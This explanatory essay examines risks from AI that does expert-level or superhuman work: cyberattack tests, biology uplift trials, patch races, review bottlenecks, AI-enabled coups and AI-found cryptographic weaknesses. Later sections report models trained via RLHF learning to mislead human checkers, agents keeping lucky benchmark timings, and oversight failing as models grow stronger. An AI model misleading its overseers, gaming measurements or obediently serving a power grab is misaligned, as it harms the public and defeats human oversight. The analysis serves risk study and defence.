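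The errors were also much smaller for work that people already do. Forecasters with outstanding records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was out by more than three years, and the AI researchers' forecast for a Millennium problem by almost 28 years. This difference is to be expected, because companies publish prices and revenue, and testers can time people on tasks they can do. Forecasters can extend those trends, but nobody has measured how far AI is from a proof that doesn't exist yet.

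That problem doesn't go away after one success. Soon after the Riemann announcement, the price in a real-money market implied that somebody would probably resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, up from a 5% chance a week earlier. Even a rise from 5% to 50% makes sense only if the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be resolved by then as if it won't. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but still calls the jump an overreaction. The news was good evidence that AI had become better at mathematics, but hardly any evidence about how far away a resolution of P versus NP is.

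## Risks from expert work done faster, more cheaply and in more fields

Most of the AI in these forecasts would never need to do better work than the best people. Suppose AI matches the best expert in every field but never beats one. A human expert could then have planned any attack that AI plans, and could follow the reasoning behind any of its work. Such AI could still be dangerous, since some kinds of harm are rare mainly because few people have the skill, time or staff to cause them.

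### More people who can do an expert's work

The number of people who would cause a given harm depends on how many are able to and what share of those want to. If 20,000 people can break into a well-defended company network, and one in 10,000 of them would do it maliciously, there are two attackers. If AI gives the same ability to 20 million people who are no more malicious, there are 2,000. The share could also rise, because people who get the skill overnight may be more likely to misuse it than experts, who have usually spent years in a profession and have careers to lose.

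The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested whether AI can supply this skill. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models had to take control of part of a simulated company's network without human help. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and hadn't planted a way in for the models to find.

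Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a 78% success rate would do that about one time in 20. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A human tester charging $150 an hour would have to finish in 67 minutes to match that price.

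*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict public users. Protective software was running on the network, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. The network was small, had no real users and didn't include the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

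The lack of defenders in AISI's test is less artificial than it sounds. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, got deep into the networks of two organisations, and only one of the two noticed and contained the initial break-in. Two organisations are a tiny sample, but the exercise also shows that human experts can break into important networks. AISI's result is therefore new for its lower price, and doesn't mean that the models were better than the best human experts.

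The setup mistake is harder to assess because nobody knows whether the models would have found another way in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the older model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" covers a wide range of defences.

A low price also changes who is worth attacking. An attacker who only wants money will pay for an attempt if:

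*chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attempt*

If an attack has a 10% chance of success, hiring an expert for $20,000 makes financial sense only if the target is worth more than $200,000. If an attempt costs $168, the target only has to be worth more than $1,680. That includes many small businesses and schools that nobody would have hired an expert to attack.

Some security officials reply that these dangers are familiar and that existing defences still work. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports supporting evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that used new kinds of weakness. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers' tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that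 this may not last.

The reply is right about what most organisations should do next, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Many organisations have survived with bad security because nobody got round to attacking them. The reply also holds less well for attacks by the strongest models. The attacks that the NCSC described relied on cheap AI models and existing tools. AISI's network, by contrast, followed many of the recommended practices, and the OpenAI models did original research to get past them. The NCSC responded to that test in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

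#### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence from biology is more reassuring but older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

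So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. People with AI got further, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. Hong and colleagues estimate from all the tasks combined that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating their results as a worst case.

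The models in the trial were also far from expert. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which models from 2026 do less often. The trial is therefore weak evidence about AI that matches the best experts.

AI has helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times the original level. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same contrast between digital and physical work.

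That contrast probably explains most of the difference between the network test and the laboratory trial. AI did the whole job itself in the network test, while a novice had to do the laboratory work by hand. People in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Cheap AI expertise can replace a human expert when the work is entirely digital, but it removes only one obstacle when the work also needs practised hands, equipment and materials.

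The physical obstacles may not last. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent harm. Robots could also do some of the handwork. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes an AI model that wrote and ran a working procedure on a laboratory robot.

### Attacks that arrive before the repairs

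An organisation may be able to deal with any single attack but not have enough time to do so. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had to fix two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. An attacker who exploited them could run programs on a website's server without logging in.

News of the flaws leaked before the repair came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026), a report from a company that runs decoy servers, dates the first request that looked like an attack to about 16 hours before the repair. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as tracing an attempt to 17 October, so somebody may have been trying to exploit the flaws four days before the repair. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the repair, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily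 limited access to their sites.

Nobody reported the expected wave of attacks. By late October, some attacks on decoy servers had succeeded, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Six weeks after the repair, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted.

This outcome could mean that the response worked or that the danger was exaggerated. To find out which, somebody would have to count the websites that stayed online without the fix. If many did and were unharmed, attacking them was probably harder than people had feared. The count could still mislead, because intruders who want to steal data have good reason to avoid detection.

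Attacks can also begin before most sites have installed a repair. In July, attacks began about 90 minutes after an emergency repair was released for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Searchlight Cyber, the company that found the flaw, says automatic updates reached many sites but millions remained vulnerable.

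An attack prepared in 90 minutes can do far more harm than the same attack prepared in a week, because fewer sites have had time to install the repair. Suppose half of the sites still vulnerable install it each day. About 96% of the initially vulnerable sites remain vulnerable after 90 minutes, but fewer than 1% do after a week, so the faster attack has more than 120 times as many targets.

#### Whether defenders gain the same speed

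AI has also helped defenders a lot in finding and fixing flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux project fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of its operating system in one month. Defenders may even have the advantage here, because one fix protects everyone who installs it.

Installing repairs is harder to speed up. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a post by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, that explains why. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an attack works, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences. Defenders often have no such signal and have to work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the same disruption as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action.

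A company might take ten days to fix a security flaw, two to prepare the repair and eight to test and install it. If attackers need 20 days to prepare an attack, the company finishes with ten days to spare. But if AI makes the attackers' work and the company's preparation 20 times faster without speeding up testing and installation, the attackers need one day and the company needs 8.1, so the company is exposed for about a week. The company falls behind even though both sides have the same AI, because only a fifth of its work gets faster, while all of the attackers' work does.

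Companies can change this by testing repairs faster, by updating automatically or by taking a system offline until it's safe, as many websites did in October. A hospital or a power station can't shut down so easily, so equal access to AI is least helpful to the organisations where an attack would do the most harm.

### More work than people can check

Most of the work that AI does isn't an attack, but somebody still has to find the mistakes in it. As long as AI does only work that experts can do, an expert can judge any single piece. The number of reviewers needed to judge all of it is:

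*reviewers = agents × pieces per agent per day ÷ pieces one reviewer can check per day*

A company that ran 1,000 agents day and night, each finishing one piece of work an hour, would produce 24,000 pieces a day. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each piece, for six hours a day, can check 12. To check everything, the company would need 2,000 reviewers at work every day, or 2,800 on staff if each works five days a week. If the agents became ten times faster, it would need a staff of 28,000 reviewers.

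Checking everything could still be worth the money. If each piece would have taken an expert four hours, the agents replace 96,000 hours of work a day with 12,000 hours of review. But the review may cost more than the agents do, so a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to skip most of it.

Checking a random 5% would take only 140 reviewers. If one piece in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the agents make 24 such mistakes a day, and even perfect reviewers would catch only one or two of them. Random checks work well for estimating how often agents go wrong and for catching a mistake that many copies of the same model keep making, but they would probably miss a single disastrous mistake.

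Choosing what to check works better. If software can pick out the riskiest 5%, and that 5% contains 80% of the serious mistakes, the same 140 people will catch about 19 a day and miss five. For automated cyber defence, the NCSC suggests judging each kind of action by factors such as its reach, impact and whether it can be undone. Deleting a database is riskier than writing a bad draft, for example, because the company may never recover the data.

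Reviewers who see one piece at a time can also miss harm that depends on several pieces together. Suppose an agent splits a harmful project into ten harmless-looking parts, and a reviewer would have to see two of them to become suspicious. If each part has a 5% chance of being randomly checked, there is only about a 9% chance that two or more are checked, and even then different reviewers may have checked them.

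Human judgment is a good safeguard when the volume of work is small enough, or the stakes high enough, for people to check every piece, as radiologists did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Checking is less of a bottleneck in mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can do most of it, but most office work has no such tool.

### Fewer people to persuade

Cheap expert labour could also replace people whose cooperation leaders need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or warn others. A leader who replaced these people with AI systems that obeyed no one else would no longer have to persuade anyone to cooperate.

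If a plot needs *n* people, and each has a probability *q* of refusing and exposing it, then:

*chance that nobody exposes the plot = (1 − q)^n*

If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 10% chance of refusing, it has about a 0.5% chance of staying secret. If AI does the work of 45 of them, that rises to 59%. Real people influence each other, so their refusals aren't independent, but the example shows why AI would only have to be competent and obedient, not better than the people it replaces.

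Davidson and colleagues mostly had stronger AI in mind. Their summary, Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, focuses on systems that surpass top experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development. They also worry that a few people could get exclusive access to such abilities. Exclusive access matters less if AI only equals the best experts, because opponents could hire equally good human experts, though far fewer of them. The argument about a loyal workforce applies unchanged to expert-level AI.

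No real case supports the argument yet, and there are reasons to doubt it. A coup usually needs armed people on the streets. AI that works only on computers could plan operations, run surveillance and write propaganda, but it couldn't replace soldiers without capable robots. The plotters would need fewer officials and analysts, but the army could still refuse to take part.

The argument also depends on the AI obeying. If developers successfully trained a model to refuse illegal orders, all its copies would refuse, which might be a better safeguard than a divided army. But if someone removed that training, or secretly made the model loyal to one person, all the copies would go along with the plot, whereas human staff rarely all fail in the same way at once.

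Using AI to seize a country would harm its citizens even if, as a more optimistic objection holds, the AI's willingness to hand power to its owner showed that people had learned to control AI. The new ruler might also be wrong about the AI's loyalty, and would already have dismissed the people who could have helped to restrain it.

Opponents, courts and journalists can also use cheap expert labour, which limits what any one group can do with it. This protects people only if access is widespread. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies share their best systems with several groups, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties. Buying from several suppliers helps if any one of them can block an illegal order, but not if a leader can give the job to the most compliant supplier.

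Wider access would also make it easier for individuals to misuse expert skills. Society could try to address the two problems separately by giving courts, legislatures and rival parties strong general AI systems, while restricting the most dangerous skills to people who pass identity checks. But whoever ran those checks would decide which security researchers and biologists could do their work, and would gain some of the power that wider access was supposed to spread.

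## Risks from work better than any human's

People prepare for dangers they can imagine. A bank hires testers to break into its network, and a health ministry studies past epidemics to plan for the next one. An AI whose best work is better than any human's, unlike one that only matches the best experts, could find an attack that no tester would think of. It could also write a program or plan with a flaw that no expert would notice, however long they spent reading it.

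### Two levels in the companies' rules

AI companies' safety rules already distinguish between increasing a known danger and creating a new kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability in each area where a model might contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger and "Critical" if it creates one with no real precedent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes non-novel from novel chemical and biological weapons.

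| Rule | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work of making a biological threat without people |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
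| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon |

The lower thresholds are mostly about breadth and cost, because they concern people getting skills that experts already have. The higher ones are closer to describing work better than any human's, but an AI could reach them without doing such work. Anthropic's policy suggests that there may be hundreds of specialists of the relevant kind, and an AI that only equalled one of them would meet the higher threshold. An AI could also meet part of OpenAI's Critical definition in biology just by automating work that people can do. Neither company has a third level in biology for AI that surpasses every specialist.

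OpenAI's Astra model has reached the higher level, Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, and that the company said it would release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards, so the company presumably thought it had specified them.

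Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic had revised the higher threshold in May, so its judgments before and after then may not be comparable.

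### Wider access and worse weapons

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink drew a similar distinction between the risks from two kinds of AI. Language models explain things and help with laboratory problems, so they could let more people cause harm that experts can already cause. Biological design tools, models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, are mainly useful to experts. They could increase the maximum harm by letting a skilled group design something worse than any natural disease.

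Sandbrink recommended different safeguards for the two kinds of AI: testing language models before release, and controlling who could use the most dangerous design tools. He also wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would help against the risks from both kinds.

The two kinds of tool now overlap more. A language model in 2023 mostly answered questions, but today's agents write software and operate specialised programs, so one system can both guide a novice and help an expert with design. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore now apply both thresholds to the same general models. Design tools have improved too. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., 2025) reports 16 working viruses with genomes written by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria, and designing a disease that spreads among people would be much harder.

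Sandbrink's distinction still applies to the risks, though it no longer separates the tools as neatly. There is also stronger evidence that AI widens access than that it raises the ceiling on harm. Researchers can run a trial to see whether novices do better with AI, but nobody can responsibly test whether an AI could design an unprecedented weapon by having it make one.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

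The best evidence of a new danger from AI comes from cryptography. Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product if they are large enough, or proved that no such way exists. Cryptographers trust systems based on these calculations because talented people have tried for decades to break them and failed, so the internet's security partly depends on an estimate of the limits of human ability.

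On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

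The companies told the US government first. They haven't named the affected algorithms, published their methods or given exact dates for the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

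*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected outsiders' guesses about what the companies had found. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was broken. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from official guidance that 256-bit curves might be open to an attack that needs no quantum computer. Neither guess has official confirmation.

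Even if Schneier's source is right, the weaknesses may be impractical to exploit, because cryptographers call a curve "broken" once any attack beats its promised security. The best published attack on a curve like P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about ten trillion years. An attack a million times faster would break the curve in this sense, but the same machine would still need ten million years to carry it out. We can't tell from the announcement whether the real weaknesses are of this kind or much worse.

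#### How governments responded

Three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified systems, warned operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use. On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA lists encryption methods to remove in its guidance but doesn't claim that anyone has broken them.

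Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the guidance asks organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use, modernise their systems and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) also asked organisations to move faster, starting with their riskiest systems. It remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

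British officials were somewhat more open. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

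A weakness can be urgent even if nobody can exploit it yet, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. If information has to stay secret for *x* years, switching to safe encryption takes *y* years, and an enemy will have a working attack in *z* years, there is a problem whenever:

*x + y > z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, the hospital needs three years to switch to new encryption, and an attack will break its current encryption in five. Spies who copy the records it sends today will be able to read them five years too early. If the hospital switches in one year instead of three, it can't protect the records already copied, but it will stop sending vulnerable ones two years sooner.

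Secrecy gives organisations time to switch, but it has drawbacks. Soghoian worries that people who don't know what is wrong will rush into expensive upgrades and take important systems down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Secrecy also protects people only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, so a third with similarly capable models could probably do so too.

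#### Was this above the human ceiling?

The discoveries look like strong candidates for work better than any human's, because generations of cryptographers had good reasons to look for such weaknesses and none published them. But codebreakers have equally good reasons not to publish. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, already knew. If the NSA did know, people had found the weaknesses without this AI. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence against that, although he was relying on what the Americans had told him.

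Outsiders also don't know how much the companies' researchers contributed, or whether the methods are new or combine old ones. The case is therefore better evidence of danger than of work better than any human's. Defenders had planned on these systems lasting several more years, and would have had to change those plans whichever advantage led to the discovery.

#### The lattice results

On 30 November, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate results about lattice cryptography, a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography. Lattices are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some questions about them appear to be hard even for quantum computers. The joint statement says these results are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses, which affect older systems.

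CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is a review by a group of outside cryptographers who had seen the work in advance. The main result is a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with lattice size than cryptographers had expected. The two NIST standards that use such lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are still safe from it, because at the sizes they use, the new attack needs far more computation than the old ones.

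A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, and a new one takes:

*2^(16 × (log₂ n)²)*

At *n* = 256, the new attack is useless because it takes 2^1024 steps, while the old one takes 2^256. At *n* = 4,096, the new attack is faster, taking 2^2304 steps instead of 2^4096. The real attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. The standards are made more secure by adding structured parts, each still of size 256, so the stronger versions don't reach the range where the new attack is better.

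CIRG expects others to improve the attack but still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also suggests combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure, which defenders could use as an alternative.

### Checking that work is correct and understanding it

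Some work better than any human's would be easy to check. If an AI claims that it can forge digital signatures, people can give it a message and see whether the forgery passes, without understanding the attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Anthropic announced both discoveries in July 2026, and neither affected any system in use.

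*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the attack on HAWK by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check because it was a subtle speed-up of an attack that nobody can carry out in practice. A proof in Lean can help with such a result, but experts still have to check that it proves the statement that matters.

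Mathematicians know from the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the theorem is true, but they can't yet explain why. This does little harm in pure mathematics. Understanding matters more for work that people act on, because it helps them predict what will happen when circumstances change. A hospital that knows why a treatment works can guess which patients it might harm. If it knows only that the treatment worked in a trial, it has to hope that future patients resemble those in the trial.

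Most work has no checker as reliable as Lean. Even software, which people can test, can hide harmful behaviour. Suppose a program does something harmful only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion 64-bit numbers, so a tester who tried a billion random ones every second for a year would have about a 0.2% chance of finding it. If an ordinary programmer had written the code, someone who read it might spot the harmful behaviour at once. But if the programmer was better than any human at hiding such behaviour, testing and reading would not be enough, and people would need a mathematical proof that the program does only what it should.

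### Weaker judges and stronger systems

If people can't judge an AI's work directly, other AIs could help them. One proposal is debate, in which two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. The idea is that a false claim should be easier to expose than to defend.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters could read the story and quote from it. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, whereas people judging work better than any human's might not understand it even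 with all the evidence.

Training an AI to win people's approval can also make it worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding answers that people were likely to approve. The models' answers didn't become more accurate, but people with a few minutes to check them accepted more of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% on reading questions and from 30% to 48% on programming problems.

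*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows. Models played four games in which one side had to supervise or catch the other. Engels and colleagues then calculated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised model was 400 Elo points stronger. They let the weaker side supervise in stages, with each trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one.

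| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

For comparison, a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of contests that favour neither side. Debate therefore helped the weaker side a lot, while the other games helped it very little. The games were artificial and used models from early 2025, so the exact percentages don't apply to today's systems. But a safeguard that fails about half the time isn't good enough by itself for dangerous work, and the failure rate rose further as the supervised models got stronger.

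For some kinds of research, such as the choice between safety proposals in TASTE, nobody can even tell how good the judges are.

### From theorems to anything with a test

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AI's success in mathematics will spread to every task with a testable result, because training a model on its own successful attempts works wherever a checker can identify them. A checker can test whether a program runs faster or whether a new training method produces a better AI. If training this way can make AI better than the best mathematicians, it should also be able to make AI better than the best AI researchers. Those researchers could then no longer rely on being ahead of the systems they are trying to control.

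One reply is that mathematics is a special case, because proof checkers are reliable and the statement to prove stays the same. Measurements in AI research are noisier, and a model can learn to exploit them. In METR's NanoGPT test, for example, agents kept timings that were fast by luck. A developer who rewarded those timings would partly be teaching a model to select lucky runs.

Another reply is that experiments are slow. A thousand one-minute checks take less than 17 hours on one computer, while a thousand two-week experiments run one after another would take 38 years. Running a hundred at once would cut this to 20 weeks, but few organisations have enough chips for that. Small experiments are quicker, but a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one.

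These replies give good reasons to expect AI research to progress more slowly than mathematics, but they don't show that it will stop at the human level. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 already used computing power more efficiently than the best expert, even though the tasks required experiments. Its submissions contained no new ideas, so the result supports Yudkowsky's claim about efficiency more strongly than his claim about surpassing people.

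His argument is most worrying because progress in safety is harder to test than progress in ability. A company can measure within days whether a new method makes a model better at programming, but it can't safely give a model a real chance to seize control of important systems to see whether it would. If AI improves fastest where results are easy to measure, its abilities could grow faster than people's knowledge of how to control them.

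### How the two kinds of risk combine

Risks from cheap expert work will probably come first in most fields, because AI usually has to match experts before it can surpass them. Anthropic's determinations in biology have followed that order so far. But AI can make a discovery beyond any human's ability while it is still expensive and unavailable to the public, as may have happened with the cryptographic weaknesses. At that stage the danger comes mainly from a few companies and governments, and from anyone who steals their models.

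When AI does better work than any human, the danger tends to spread, because the capability doesn't stay for long with the people who first have it. If computing costs keep falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a discovery that takes $1 million of computing today would take about $1,000 in five years. Copying an attack is cheaper still, since anyone who has the finished program can use it without repeating the discovery.

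Several safeguards help with both kinds of risk. Protecting models from theft keeps both cheap expertise and new discoveries away from criminals. Testing a model before release gives defenders time, whether it reveals a familiar skill or a new one. Human review helps much less once the work is too difficult for the reviewers, so defences that work without anyone predicting the attack become more important. One is to combine encryption schemes based on different mathematics. If each of two schemes has a 5% chance of failing in the next ten years, and the failures are independent, then the chance that both fail is:

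*0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%*

The real chance would be higher, because an AI that can break one scheme is more likely to be able to break the other.

Speed makes a higher ceiling more dangerous because it shortens the time between surprises. If new weaknesses appear at a steady rate, the average number that people haven't yet dealt with is:

*open weaknesses = new weaknesses per year × years needed to fix each one*

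If people find a serious weakness in widely used cryptography once every ten years, and replacing the affected systems takes five, an average of half a weakness is unfixed at any time, and much of the time there is nothing to fix. If an AI found one every month, an average of 60 would be unfixed, even if each discovery was no cleverer than the human ones. Designing systems so that organisations could replace their cryptography in six months would reduce that to six.
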